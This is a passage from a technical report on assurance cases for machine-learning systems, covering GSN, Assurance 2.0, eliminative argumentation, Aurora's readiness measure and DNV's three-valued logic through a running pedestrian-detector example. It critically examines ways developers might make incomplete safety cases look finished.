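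They contrast this with GSN's treatment of disputes, in which an element is either valid or defeated. GSN uses a diamond to mark goals without support, but it has no mark for a goal whose supporting argument reviewers no longer trust.

People disagree about whether the evaluators who approve a system should see the defeaters. Bloomfield and colleagues quote a colleague, Shankar, who holds that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate", so evaluators should judge the finished argument by itself. The opposing view is that evaluators will have their own doubts and will want to know whether the developers considered them. The software can show or hide defeaters. For a partly complete case, showing them seems better, because an evaluator deciding whether to tolerate a gap needs to know what worried the developers about it.

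### Eliminative argumentation

In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013) build on an idea that Francis Bacon published in 1620. They hold that a claim is justified only to the extent that someone has eliminated the reasons for doubting it. In their view, a successful test supports a claim only when it removes a particular doubt.

They look for doubts in three places. A *rebutting* defeater is a counterexample to a claim, an *undermining* defeater is a reason to distrust a piece of evidence, and an *undercutting* defeater is a circumstance in which the conclusion might not follow even though the premises are true. (SCSC uses some of the same words differently. In its guidance on challenges, a goal rebuts and a solution undercuts, whatever they are aimed at.)

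Their example is a medical device with a keypad. One claim is that the keypad's markings are unambiguous. The evidence is a design review that found no ambiguities and logs that show no user errors. In a GSN diagram, this part of the argument looks finished because the claim has two solutions beneath it and no diamond marking it as undeveloped.

Goodenough and colleagues then redraw it as a "confidence map", which also shows the doubts. The map breaks the general doubts down into six specific ones:

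| Evidence | Doubt | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Design review | The reviewers may have looked at an outdated design | Eliminated |
| Design review | The review process may have been deficient | Eliminated |
| Usage logs | The logs may be inaccurate | Eliminated |
| Usage logs | There may have been too few trials to expose every ambiguity | Eliminated |
| Usage logs | The users may have been atypical | Remains |
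| Usage logs | The conditions of use may have been atypical | Remains |

A shaded circle in the map shows where Goodenough and colleagues consider further doubt not credible. Four of the six doubts have been eliminated, which they write as 4|6, pronounced "four out of six". They stress that this isn't a fraction or the probability that the claim is true.

The count can make a more careful developer look worse. A developer who thinks of two doubts and eliminates both gets 2|2, while one who thinks of 20 and eliminates 18 gets 18|20. Goodenough and colleagues partly avoid this problem by concentrating on the doubts that remain rather than the total. But the list still contains only doubts that someone thought of. The researchers accept that people can always raise more, and that in practice developers stop when they no longer find the next doubt credible.

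The method would be useful for the pedestrian detector because it exposes weaknesses in claims that already have evidence. G6 has a test report and no diamond, but the labels in the test set could be wrong, or the test images could be nearly identical to some training images. A confidence map would include these doubts even though GSN's marks for unfinished parts don't apply to them.

Bloomfield and colleagues support eliminative argumentation in Assurance 2.0 but prefer positive arguments. In their version, an author attaches the exact negation of a claim, such as "the system is unsafe", and tries to refute every reason it might be true. They note reports of its successful use on real systems, and one paper they cite is about the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN.

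### Four ways to write G7

With no winter test results, the carmaker could put any of the following in its case.

| State | Wording | In GSN | In SACM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeveloped | "The model is robust in weather absent from the test set" | Goal with a hollow diamond | needsSupport |
| Assumption | "Weather outside the test set does not matter" | Oval marked A, attached to G4 | assumed |
| Doubt | "The model may miss people in snow because falling flakes blur their outlines" | Goal with a Challenges arrow to G7 | Claim with a counter relationship to G7 |
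| Accepted residual risk | "The model may miss people in fog or snow, but the risk is small enough to accept" | Challenge left in place, with the reasons in the accompanying text | Counter relationship, with the acceptance in a note or tagged value |

The undeveloped version is accurate but contains little information about what could go wrong. The doubt is more informative because it describes a way the detector might fail, which the testing team can look for. The diamond is still needed, because refuting this doubt would leave G7 without support.

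The assumption is vague, and neither of its likely meanings is acceptable. It could mean that the car will never encounter fog or snow, but the operating domain explicitly includes both, and SCSC says that a supporting argument shouldn't contradict its context. It could also mean that the detector works as well in fog and snow as in the weather it was tested in, but that restates G7 as an assumption, without requiring evidence for it.

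To accept the risk, the maker must at least estimate it. Suppose the city has fog or snow on 40 days a year. If the detector misses someone, the car may hit them. It's hard to see how the maker could call the risk insignificant without evidence about how often the detector fails. That claim would be more plausible for hail that falls for a few minutes a year, particularly if the car slows down whenever it detects hail.

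### When an assumption hides a gap

Turning an open claim into an assumption makes a case look more finished without adding evidence. GSN doesn't allow an assumption to support a goal, so the maker would delete G7 and attach the assumption to the side of G4 as an oval. G4 would then rest only on G6, whose branch ends in a test report. If the maker did the same with G5, the diagram would have no diamonds left to mark undeveloped claims.

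The change is even easier in SACM, where the maker replaces needsSupport with assumed. In Assurance 2.0, the claim's value goes from unsupported to true, which can make the claims above it true as well. A residual risk has a similar effect, because it is a doubt that the software treats as false, as if someone had refuted it. In both cases the software accepts the maker's judgement, and a person has to check whether the justification is sound.

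Authors can't attach a justification to an assumption in GSN, because its context arrows start only from goals and strategies. They can explain the assumption in the accompanying text, and a reviewer who isn't satisfied can challenge it. Bloomfield and colleagues, however, require an adequate justification for every assumption before a case counts as sound.

Some assumptions are legitimate. The detector team may have to assume that the brakes work as specified, because another team is responsible for them. The case for the whole car should then replace this assumption with a reference to the braking team's argument. Other assumptions can't be fully proved, such as the assumption in Rushby's small example that the list of hazards is complete. A reviewer can still ask how thoroughly the developers searched for hazards.

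Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that developers who lack some evidence could temporarily assume the claim it is meant to support, to check whether the rest of the argument holds. The carmaker could do this with G7 in summer. It might find that even a perfect winter test wouldn't be enough for G4, perhaps because nobody has considered how the detector performs at night. It would then have to mark G7 as undeveloped again before delivering the case.

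A reasonable rule of thumb is that authors shouldn't assume what they could find out by doing more work on their own system. The maker could settle G7 with a winter of testing, so it should leave the claim open or stop claiming that the detector works in fog and snow. G5 is less clear-cut, because nobody can measure performance on the road before launch. But the maker can measure it afterwards, so if it assumes G5, a reviewer should insist that someone checks the assumption once the cars are in use and has the authority to withdraw them if the assumption proves false.

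## What it means for an assurance case to be complete

A carmaker that calls its safety case complete could mean that every branch of the argument ends in evidence or a declared assumption, that no placeholders remain, that the claims cover all the hazards, or that the evidence is strong enough. A case can meet any one of these conditions and fail another, as four versions of the pedestrian detector's case show.

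| What "complete" means | A version that passes | Why it is still incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Every branch ends in evidence or a declared assumption | The maker puts its test report under G7 as well as G6, and a monitoring plan under G5 | The evidence for G7 is too weak, because the test set has no fog or snow |
| No placeholders remain | The maker delivers the case before winter, with specific wording in every claim | G5 and G7 have nothing beneath them |
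| The claims cover all the hazards | The maker writes a claim for every hazard, but the solution under G7 reads "{report on winter tests}" | A placeholder stands where the report should be |
| The evidence is strong enough | The maker has excellent evidence that the detector rarely misses anyone | No claim covers false alarms, in which the car brakes hard for nobody and the car behind hits it |

Software can find an empty branch of the argument or a placeholder left in curly brackets, but people have to judge whether the case covers every hazard and whether the evidence is good enough, which matter more for safety.

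The usual way of building a GSN argument only guarantees that every branch ends in evidence. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) summarises the six-step method of Tim Kelly, one of GSN's developers. The author states a claim, clarifies its terms, chooses a strategy, clarifies the basis of the strategy, and writes the claims beneath it. The author repeats these five steps until direct evidence can support every claim, then cites that evidence as the sixth step. Hawkins keeps the method but has the author pause after each level of claims to look for reasons they might be false. One motive is Charles Haddon-Cave's report on the loss of a Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. He found that the aircraft's safety case "missed the key dangers", a flaw that more evidence about the hazards already listed wouldn't have fixed.

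Authors often assume coverage, as in Rushby's small example. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) starts from a similar assumption but replaces it with a separate argument for trusting the hazard list. The detector's case has a similar weakness in G2, the claim that the safety requirements are adequate. The evidence for G2 is a review that traces each requirement to a hazard. This would expose an unnecessary requirement but miss a hazard that has no requirement. A reviewer should also ask for a trace from each hazard to a requirement, and for an account of how the maker searched for hazards.

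To judge whether evidence is strong enough, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, recommend asking how well it discriminates between a claim and its negation. One measure they describe, for evidence *e* and claim *c*, is

[P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)] ÷ [P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*)]

where P(*e* | *c*) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. Suppose the maker would get a good test report 90% of the time if G6 were true and 10% of the time if it were false. The measure is then (0.9 − 0.1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8, which is strong support. As evidence for G7, the same report scores about zero, because good results on dry and rainy days are roughly as likely whether or not the detector works in snow. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise reviewers to apply the idea informally, without numbers.

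### Assurance deficits

Hawkins and colleagues use the term assurance deficit for any gap in knowledge that prevents total confidence in a safety argument. Every real case has some deficits because its evidence is imperfect. Even the results of a routine software test can be misleading, since the test cases may not capture the safety requirements, the testers may have tested the wrong version, or someone may have corrupted the results before the analysis. A complete case is therefore, at most, one whose authors have looked for the deficits and can explain why the remaining ones are tolerable.

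Hawkins and colleagues want authors to put this explanation in a separate confidence argument. The main argument contains only claims about the system and its hazards. Small black rectangles on its arrows mark the points where a confidence argument applies, and there are three kinds of point:

- Where claims support another claim, the author has to show that they are enough to establish it.
- Where the argument relies on context, such as a hazard list, the author has to show that the context is appropriate and trustworthy.
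- Where evidence supports a claim, the author has to show that the evidence is relevant and that nobody made serious mistakes in producing it.

At each point, the author gives reasons for believing that part of the argument, shows that the search for deficits was thorough, and argues that the remaining deficits are too small to cause concern. For the arrow between G6 and its test report, the maker might describe how it checked the labels and made sure that no test images were also in the training set. Hawkins and colleagues keep the two arguments apart because mixing them tends to produce long, rambling cases whose weaknesses are easy to overlook.

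Reviewers can also use deficits to decide where to look for evidence against a claim. Hawkins and colleagues describe deficits as "blind spots", where the missing evidence might support the claim or contradict it. In their example, the claim is that a piece of software always returns a value. If nobody has analysed the program's control flow, a reviewer should ask how likely that analysis is to find an infinite loop. For G7, the reviewer should ask how likely winter tests are to show that the detector misses people. The chance is probably too large to ignore, because snow covers clothing and blurs outlines.

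Guidance from the University of York lists four ways to manage a deficit. For G7, they could look like this:

| Approach | What the carmaker could do |
|---|---|
| Change the design or the requirements | Add a thermal camera that detects people in fog |
| Restrict how the system operates | Keep the cars off the road in fog and snow |
| Get the missing information | Run the winter tests |
| Accept the risk | Explain why failures in fog and snow would be rare or harmless enough |

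Developers can combine the approaches over time. The York guidance suggests starting with restrictions and loosening them as experience accumulates, so that assurance grows without exposing anyone to intolerable risk. The maker could launch for use only in dry and rainy weather, then add snow after the tests.

### Why the standard depends on the stage

An assurance case with missing parts can be acceptable in the middle of a project. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) let developers ignore missing parts during construction, or assume they are good, but call them "catastrophic" in a final evaluation. Developers use an unfinished case to find out what to do next, whereas evaluators use the finished one to decide whether the system goes into service.

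The carmaker can ignore G7 and still check whether the test report supports G6. If it temporarily assumes G7 instead, it can check the steps above G7.

Developers also need a way to keep track of what they skipped. In their earlier paper, Bloomfield and Rushby accept that assurance that starts early in the design will necessarily be incomplete. When developers can't yet show that some claims guarantee the one above, they can add a claim that reads "something missing here". Together, the claims then formally guarantee the one above, and the unsupported claim marks the gap. The carmaker could add one beside G6 and G7 if it suspected that the two weren't enough but hadn't yet worked out that night driving was the problem.

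Bloomfield and Rushby set out the assessment as a series of checks:

1. **Completeness.** If parts of the case are missing, the assessment doesn't stop but continues in a relaxed mode.
2. **Logical validity.** The developers check that the claims fit together as a logical argument. They correct minor errors, such as a misspelled claim, without treating the argument as invalid. An invalid argument goes back for revision.
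3. **Deductiveness.** The developers ask of each step whether the lower claims, if true, would guarantee the upper one. If not, they can revise the step or decide to proceed with a weaker, inductive one.
4. **Soundness and other doubts.** People judge whether the justification for each step and the weight of the evidence are good enough. They attach a defeater to anything they don't accept.

A case that passes moves on to the next kind of assessment, and the last three checks can be done in any order. In the relaxed mode, the carmaker can run the other checks before winter, but it can't call the case finished.

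At the end of the project, the argument should be what Bloomfield and Rushby call *fully valid*. It must be logically valid, evidence must support all its claims, every step must be deductive, and no defeaters may remain unresolved. It is also *sound* if human evaluators attest that the reasoning and evidence are good enough. These requirements also apply to hazard coverage, because a step from "we have dealt with each listed hazard" to "the system is safe" can be deductive only if another claim states that the list is complete, and that claim needs its own evidence.

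Bloomfield and Rushby allow exceptions for steps that can't credibly be made deductive. Developers can cover the shortfall with a justified assumption or a small residual risk. By default, the software that supports the method treats every step as deductive and sound until someone attaches a defeater, so a case that nobody has examined critically can look as good as one that passed a rigorous review.

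Bloomfield and Rushby's rule for when to stop is *indefeasibility*, which means confidence that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. This standard is very demanding for ML. They warn that it may be infeasible to work out after the fact why an ML system should have the properties claimed for it, because such systems lack the kind of design that would provide reasons. If they are right, some ML cases could have evidence under every claim and still never be complete by this standard.

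### Cases designed to stay open

Some authors write assurance cases to allow for evidence that will keep arriving. In *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (2023), Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues include both the evidence that exists and the evidence they expect later. They mark the expected evidence as unavailable and state in advance how much difference it would make. They rate confidence as unknown, low, moderate or high.

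In a small example, the doubt is that a sorting routine has a defect. The developers have inspected the code and run unit tests but do not yet have a formal proof. One rule allows moderate confidence based on the inspection and tests, and a second allows high confidence once the proof is available. Diemert and colleagues also apply the method to part of a safety case for a Canadian air traffic control system, where two aircraft using the same identification code could cause a controller to see the wrong altitude. Simulations support the claim that the software detects duplicate codes, but the analysis of whether the simulations cover the hazardous scenarios is unavailable. Until it is available, the rule allows only low confidence in the simulations' coverage.

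The carmaker could write similar rules for G5, the claim that performance holds after deployment:

| Evidence available | Confidence in G5 |
|---|---|
| Monitoring plan only | Low |
| Plan and six months of good results from the fleet | Moderate |
| Plan and good results from every season | High |

This is more informative than a hollow diamond, and it makes it harder for the maker to lower its standards later, because the rules exist before the results. The levels still depend on judgement, and new evidence may reduce confidence. If the fleet starts failing to detect people, confidence in G5 should fall below "low", whatever the plan was.

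#### Placeholders that software fills in during use

In a dynamic assurance case, the system itself updates the case while it operates, as the underwater vehicle of Calinescu and colleagues does.

For every 10 metres, the vehicle needs 20 accurate measurements for at most 120 joules. Suppose, with invented figures, that it has one working sensor, which takes five measurements a second. Each costs four joules, and 80% are accurate enough. (In the study, accuracy also depends on speed, which this calculation leaves out.)

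| Situation | Time for 10 metres | Measurements | Accurate ones | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s, sensor at full rate | 5 s | 25 | 20 | 100 J |
| 2 m/s, sensor slows to four a second | 5 s | 20 | 16 | 80 J |
| 1.6 m/s, sensor still at four a second | 6.25 s | 25 | 20 | 100 J |

When the sensor slows down, the old configuration no longer meets the accuracy requirement. The software calculates that a speed of 1.6 m/s would meet it, switches to that speed, and adds the calculation to the assurance case as evidence. The real system does this calculation with probabilistic model checking, a technique that computes probabilities and averages from a mathematical model of the system.

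After each update, the case has no blanks and every requirement has current evidence, but its coverage of hazards is no better than before. Calinescu and colleagues assume that the vehicle's underlying systems and its requirements are correct, and leave the argument for both outside their method. If the developers had forgotten to require the vehicle to avoid divers, the updated case would still have good evidence for every listed requirement, but the list would be inadequate.

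An assurance case like this also needs a safe response for when the software can't complete it. The vehicle stops, and the currency trading system in the study's other example skips the order, so it never trades on stale data.

The pedestrian detector is harder to treat this way. The vehicle's software can calculate energy and measurement rates from a simple model, but nobody has a comparable formula for how well an ML model recognises people in snow.

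Researchers disagree about whether GSN is adequate for dynamic cases. Calinescu and colleagues used its existing pattern symbols. Belle, Hemmati and Lethbridge argue in *A vision for the dynamic safety assurance of ML-enabled autonomous driving systems* that the notation needs new elements for things like monitors and real-time updates. Their position paper proposes these extensions without testing them, so it doesn't show that the existing symbols fail in practice.

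### Aurora's Autonomy Readiness Measure

Managers and investors often want a single number for how close a case is to completion. Aurora, an American developer of driverless trucks, published one called the Autonomy Readiness Measure for its first route, between Dallas and Houston. Its *First Quarter 2023 Shareholder Letter* defines this as "a weighted measure of completeness across all claims" in the safety case for that route.

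Aurora (2022) reported almost 500 claims in its safety case for driving with nobody behind the wheel, compared with about 200 for driving with a human operator on board. The company assigns each claim to a team that gathers evidence, then assesses whether the evidence is sufficient. This makes its measure of completeness more meaningful than a count of claims that have some document attached.

| Date | Autonomy Readiness Measure |
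|---|---|
| 31 March 2023 | 44% |
| 30 June 2023 | 65% |
| Third quarter of 2023 | 84% |
| Mid-January 2024 | 93% |
| End of October 2024 | 97% |
| April 2025 | 100% |

The measure rose by 49 points in under ten months, but the last seven points took about 15 months more. At the 2023 rate, the case would have been complete in early 2024. One likely reason for the slowdown is that developers finish the easier claims first. Aurora's *Third Quarter 2024 Shareholder Letter* (2024) lists what was still open at 97%: parts of driving on surface streets, some rarer kinds of road construction, and a few claims about the truck's redundant systems. The claims about redundant systems were important because a truck needs redundant brakes, steering and power to operate safely without a driver.

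Exactly what the percentage represents is also unclear. The 2023 letter describes it as the share of work needed to get from "Feature Complete", when the truck had all the capabilities it needed for the route, to "Aurora Driver Ready". But Aurora had just reached Feature Complete, so by that description the percentage should have been near zero, not 44%. Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Shareholder Letter* (2024) explains that the company originally expected to reach Aurora Driver Ready at about 95%, with the last 5% for claims about the truck itself. It then merged that milestone with the commercial launch. Defining the percentage as a weighted share of all claims fits these figures better, but Aurora's letters don't give the weights, so outsiders can't tell how much a claim about the brakes counts.

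Aurora didn't launch at 97%. The company had committed not to start driverless operations until the case was closed, and it postponed the launch from the end of 2024 to April 2025. ABC News' *Autonomous truck company Aurora delays hauling freight without human drivers until April* quotes its chief executive, Chris Urmson, as wanting "extremely high confidence in the system". A board of senior leaders decides whether to operate and can approve a case, impose restrictions or postpone, so the percentage tracked progress but didn't determine whether Aurora could launch.

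Driverless runs began on 27 April 2025. According to Aurora's *First Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025), the company had validated the system for that one route, in daytime and clear weather, with two types of trailer. It planned to validate driving at night and in rain later that year. The 100% figure therefore applied only to those conditions, and each expansion would need further evidence.

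Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses twelve acceptance criteria to decide whether its system is ready for the road (Waymo, 2025). When results are averaged, strong results in one area can hide a weak result in another, and separate criteria make this less likely.

### Why 60% complete does not mean 60% confidence

The pedestrian detector's case has five claims at the bottom of the argument: G2, G3, G5, G6 and G7. Three of them have evidence, so the carmaker could report that its case is 60% complete. But it could change that figure considerably without making the detector any safer.

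| Change to the case | Claims with evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| The maker splits G7 into one claim for fog and one for snow | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| The maker splits G3 into one claim for images and one for labels | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| The maker runs winter tests, which go badly, and files the report under G7 | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| The maker turns G5 and G7 into assumptions | 3 of 3 | 100% |

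The winter tests row is the most worrying because the score has gone up by 20 points even though the maker now has good reason to think that the detector misses people in snow. A measure like Aurora's should avoid this error because someone has to accept the evidence before the claim closes. Its score could still depend on how the author divides the claims, unless the weights change to compensate.

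Even an accurate count has little to do with confidence. Suppose the case is 60% complete and the maker is certain of G2, G3 and G6. The probability that all five claims are true is then the probability that G5 and G7 are both true. That is zero if the detector can't see people in snow, and 100% if it handles snow well and its performance never declines.

Weighting the claims by importance would help managers plan the work, but it wouldn't turn the score into a probability. If G7 counted for half of the total and the other four claims shared the rest equally, the score would drop to 37.5%. That would correctly show that the winter tests are a large part of the remaining work, but it wouldn't predict their results.

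## How one open claim affects the claims above it

The pedestrian detector's safety case gives no support for G5, the claim that performance holds after deployment, or for G7, the claim that the model is robust in weather absent from the test set. GSN marks only those two goals as undeveloped, so someone has to work out which of the claims above them are affected.

Clarissa/ASCE, the software for Assurance 2.0, has explicit rules for how an open claim affects the claims above it. ASCE is Adelard's editor for assurance cases, and Clarissa is a set of tools that a team led by Honeywell built on top of it.

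### The rules in Clarissa/ASCE

The software marks every claim as true, false or unsupported. It starts at the bottom of the argument, where Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish five kinds of leaf. A "subcase" here is the argument and evidence beneath a claim.

| Leaf | Value | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim with no subcase | Unsupported | G7 before the winter tests |
| Assumption with a justification | True | "The brakes respond within the time in their specification" |
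| Defeater accepted as a residual risk, with a justification | False | "The model may miss people in hail" |
| Reference to a separate case | The value of that case's top claim, or unsupported if it has none yet | The braking team's safety case |
| Evidence | Makes the claim that describes it true, if the evidence is present | A test report, for "the model found 99% of the people in the test images" |

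Treating an accepted residual risk as false means proceeding as if the problem didn't exist, which is reasonable only if there is a good justification for accepting the risk.

One claim states what the evidence is, such as the detection rate in the test report. The claim above it states what the evidence means, such as G6, that the model is accurate enough on the test set. People have to judge whether the lower claim supports G6. G6 is true if the lower claim strongly supports it, false if the lower claim strongly contradicts it, and unsupported if the lower claim makes little difference either way.

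A claim higher up is true only if all its subclaims and any side-claim are true. Otherwise it is unsupported. A side-claim states the conditions under which a step in the argument works. For G4, it could be "G6 and G7 together cover every condition in the safety requirements". Bloomfield and Rushby note that a side-claim has a different purpose from a subclaim but the same effect on the logic.

Suppose the maker has good evidence for the side-claim, and for G2, G3 and G6. The rules then give the following results.

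| Step | Claim | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | G2, G3, G6 | True | Each has adequate evidence |
| 2 | G5, G7 | Unsupported | Neither has a subcase |
| 3 | G4 | Unsupported | G7 isn't true |
| 4 | G1 | Unsupported | G4 and G5 aren't true |

Successful winter tests would make G7 and G4 true, but G1 would stay unsupported because of G5. G1 would also be unsupported if all five claims at the bottom of the case were empty.

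Strong evidence in one branch rarely makes up for a gap in another. If the car also has a radar that can find pedestrians, the maker might want to argue that the camera *or* the radar works. Bloomfield and colleagues reject such arguments for redundant systems. The maker could develop only the camera's branch, even though nobody knows in advance which sensor will be working. The maker should instead argue that the car is safe when both sensors work, when only the camera works, and when only the radar works. All three claims have to be true. The first is needed because the sensors might interfere with each other.

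Under the rules, a problem with one claim affects only the claims above it. If a reviewer doubts the maker's definition of "acceptably safe" at the top of the case, the claims below keep their values, even though the tests may have measured the wrong thing. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that one could argue for spreading doubt downwards too, and that any rule for spreading it can be disputed. They mainly want to find out whether the argument is valid and, if it isn't, which parts probably need work.

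### What an active defeater does

A defeater is active until someone refutes it or accepts it as a residual risk. While it is active, the claim it affects is unsupported, however good the evidence beneath that claim. If the defeater points at a piece of evidence or a reasoning step, the affected claim is the one directly above that evidence or step.

For example, a reviewer might attach the defeater "some labels may be wrong" to G3, the claim that the training data are adequate. G3 immediately becomes unsupported, even though it has an audit beneath it. If the maker investigates and finds many wrong labels, G3 stays unsupported. A reader therefore has to look at the defeater itself to tell whether the doubt has been confirmed or has yet to be investigated.

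An objection that has been only partly answered still leaves the claim above it unsupported. In an example from Bloomfield and colleagues, an electrician has installed a light, and the argument that the light is OK is that its bulb, switch and wiring are all OK. A defeater, or objection, is that this isn't enough because any of the three could soon fail. The electrician shows that the bulb is a long-lasting LED, but nobody has investigated the switch or the wiring. The objection is therefore unsupported rather than refuted, which leaves the claim that the light is OK unsupported too.

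This makes it hard to ignore a doubt by accident. It also lets anyone who can edit the case reopen it by typing a vague sentence, which the developers then have to spend time answering.

### Why a false claim does not make its parent false

If the model misses many people in snow during the winter tests, G7 is false. Under the Clarissa/ASCE rules, G4 is then unsupported rather than false.

In this argument, G4 follows if G6 and G7 are both true. The argument doesn't cover the case where G7 is false, and inferring that G4 must then be false is a fallacy known as denying the antecedent. "If it is snowing, the road is slippery" doesn't imply that the road is safe when it isn't snowing, because there could be ice. Similarly, the standard of robustness in G7 might be stricter than the safety requirements in G4, so a model could fail G7 and still meet G4.

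Sometimes the parent claim really is false, for example if the safety requirements include the performance in snow that the model failed to achieve. The software can't detect this because it doesn't interpret the wording of claims. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest adding a defeater that states the exact negation of the claim, which they call an *exact defeater*. The maker could attach "the model does not meet its safety requirements" to G4 and put the winter results beneath it. G4 is then false if the exact defeater is true, true if it is false, and unsupported if it is unsupported. Even if G4 is false, G1 would only be unsupported, unless someone attached an exact defeater there as well.

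In 2024, when Bloomfield and colleagues published these rules, the software did not yet implement the ones for refuting claims.

A manager who looks only at G1 will see "unsupported" both when nobody has tested the detector in snow and when tests have shown that it misses people. In the first situation the maker needs more evidence, and in the second it probably needs a better detector.

### Ways to close the pedestrian detector's case

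Bloomfield and colleagues call a case *closed* when it has no unsupported claims, disconnected parts or active defeaters. To close this case, the maker has to deal with both G5 and G7. Some changes would delay the launch or narrow what the maker can claim, and others would only hide the gap.

| Change | Result in the software | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Run winter tests and get good results | G7 and G4 become true | Delay, and the results might be bad |
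| Remove fog and snow from the operating domain | G7 goes, but the maker needs a new claim that the car doesn't rely on the detector in fog or snow | Scope: the detector is less useful |
| Mark G7 as an assumption | G7 and G4 become true | Honesty: the maker could have tested G7 |
| Delete G7 and accept the doubt that G6 isn't enough for G4 | G4 becomes true | Honesty, unless the maker can show that the risk is small |
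| Put the existing test report under G7 | G7 and G4 become true until someone objects | Honesty: the report doesn't cover fog or snow |
| Replace G5 with a claim that the maker will notice and respond to a fall in performance | The new claim is true if the monitoring plan is good | Scope: G1 has to promise less |
| Move G5 to a separate case owned by the fleet monitoring team | G5 stays unsupported until that team can support it | None, but the gap is still there |

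Citing the existing test report is the easiest way to get an unsupported claim past the software, which checks that evidence is present but not what it covers. Somebody has to read the report to notice that it doesn't cover the claim.

If a reviewer attaches a doubt to G7 and the maker accepts it as a residual risk, the software treats the doubt as false and ignores it. G7 then goes back to being unsupported because it still has no subcase, so the maker would have to delete G7 and accept a doubt about the step from G6 to G4 instead.

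The most defensible combination is to run the winter tests and replace G5 with the weaker claim about monitoring. If the maker can't wait for the tests, it could launch with the narrower operating domain, provided it can support the new claim about fog and snow.

### DNV's three-valued logic

Researchers at DNV, a Norwegian assurance company, and two Norwegian universities have proposed different rules. Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, use the values true, false and uncertain. They call a claim at the bottom of an argument true or false only if there is strong knowledge behind it, which requires all of the following:

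- The evidence points consistently in one direction, there is enough of it, and someone has looked for counter-evidence.
- Its interpretation is uncontroversial.
- Its source is trustworthy and has no conflict of interest, or an independent party has verified it.
- The people who produced it used recognised methods correctly, or independent experts have approved any new ones.

If the knowledge is weaker, assessors can still treat the claim as an assumption provided someone can control it, which means reliably enforcing it or detecting when it stops being true and responding. They can also treat it as an assumption if it is reasonable to demand that somebody else controls it. Otherwise, the claim is uncertain.

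G7 fails both tests before winter, so it is uncertain. G5 might qualify as an assumption, since the maker can monitor its fleet and withdraw the cars. That counts as reliable only if the monitoring would detect a decline before a car hit someone.

The values of the lower claims then determine the values of the claims above them. "Not" swaps true and false and leaves uncertain unchanged. The table gives the usual three-valued versions of "and" and "or", which the logician Stephen Kleene devised, and the rule that Hafver and colleagues propose for a step with a justification. In the last column, A is the sub-argument and B is the justification for relying on it. The justification has the same role as a side-claim.

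| A | B | A and B | A or B | Claim supported by A, with justification B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | True | True |
| True | Uncertain | Uncertain | True | Uncertain |
| True | False | False | True | Uncertain |
| Uncertain | True | Uncertain | True | Uncertain |
| Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Uncertain | False | False | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| False | True | False | True | False |
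| False | Uncertain | False | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| False | False | False | False | Uncertain |

In the last column, the claim takes the value of the sub-argument if the justification is true. If the justification is false or uncertain, the claim is uncertain regardless of the sub-argument's value, because nobody knows whether the sub-argument is relevant.

For a single step like this, Hafver and colleagues' rule differs from Clarissa/ASCE's in only one of the nine rows. When the sub-argument is false and the justification is true, their rule makes the claim false, while Clarissa/ASCE's leaves it unsupported. A false sub-argument can therefore make the top claim false, but their rule also requires a stronger justification. To avoid denying the antecedent, the justification has to show that the claim is true if the sub-argument is true *and* false if the sub-argument is false.

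#### The crack detector

Hafver and colleagues demonstrate the method on an ML tool that detects cracks in photographs of a structure. The top claim is that the tool detects cracks as well as a human expert who inspects the structure up close. The available evidence, which is strong in the example, comes from a test in which the tool found cracks about as often as experts who looked at the same photographs.

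The step from the test to the top claim needs a justification, which is that experts looking at photographs perform about as well as experts on site. Three things bear on this:

| Statement | Treatment |
|---|---|
| The test photographs are similar to those from real inspections | True, because the knowledge is strong |
| The photographs cover at least the areas that an expert would have inspected up close | Assumption, because the inspectors can control and check it |
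| Experts might find more cracks on site than in photographs | Defeater, with the value uncertain |

The defeater makes the justification uncertain, and therefore the top claim too. More testing on photographs wouldn't help, because the doubt is about the standard of comparison, and the tool may only be as good as experts working under a handicap.

This example only illustrates the method, which Hafver and colleagues say they have not yet tested or validated on real cases.

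#### The two methods on the pedestrian detector

This section compares the methods on G4, treating G6 and G7 as the sub-argument and the side-claim about covering every condition as the justification. In two of the situations below, the justification is uncertain because nobody has considered driving at night.

| Situation | G4 in Clarissa/ASCE | G4 in DNV's method |
|---|---|---|
| No winter tests yet | Unsupported | Uncertain |
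| Good winter tests | True | True |
| Bad winter tests | Unsupported | False |
| Good winter tests, night driving not considered | Unsupported | Uncertain |
| Bad winter tests, night driving not considered | Unsupported | Uncertain |

DNV's method is more informative about bad winter tests, but the last row shows a weakness. A model that misses too many people in snow fails its requirements whether or not anyone has considered night driving. Yet if nobody has considered night driving, G4 changes from false to uncertain, so a second flaw makes the argument look better. A reviewer who uses this method should check for false claims lower in the argument before accepting "uncertain" at the top.

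### Can three values rank the gaps?

Three-valued methods can locate gaps in a large case. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) describes an addition to ASCE that converts a case into a logic program, in which evidence becomes facts and steps in the argument become rules. The program tries to derive the top claim. If it fails, it tries to derive the claim's negation and returns an explanation that includes any unresolved defeaters. In an example about a drone's software, one rule required the software to meet its intent, be correct and be innocuous. When the case lacked the last property, the explanation included it.

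Neither the explanation nor the values show which gap matters most, though. If the maker closed G5 and G7 but had no evidence about hail, which falls on the city for a few minutes a year, G1 would still be unsupported or uncertain, as it was when the maker had no evidence about fog or snow. A method that gives the same result in both cases seems of little use for deciding what to fix first.

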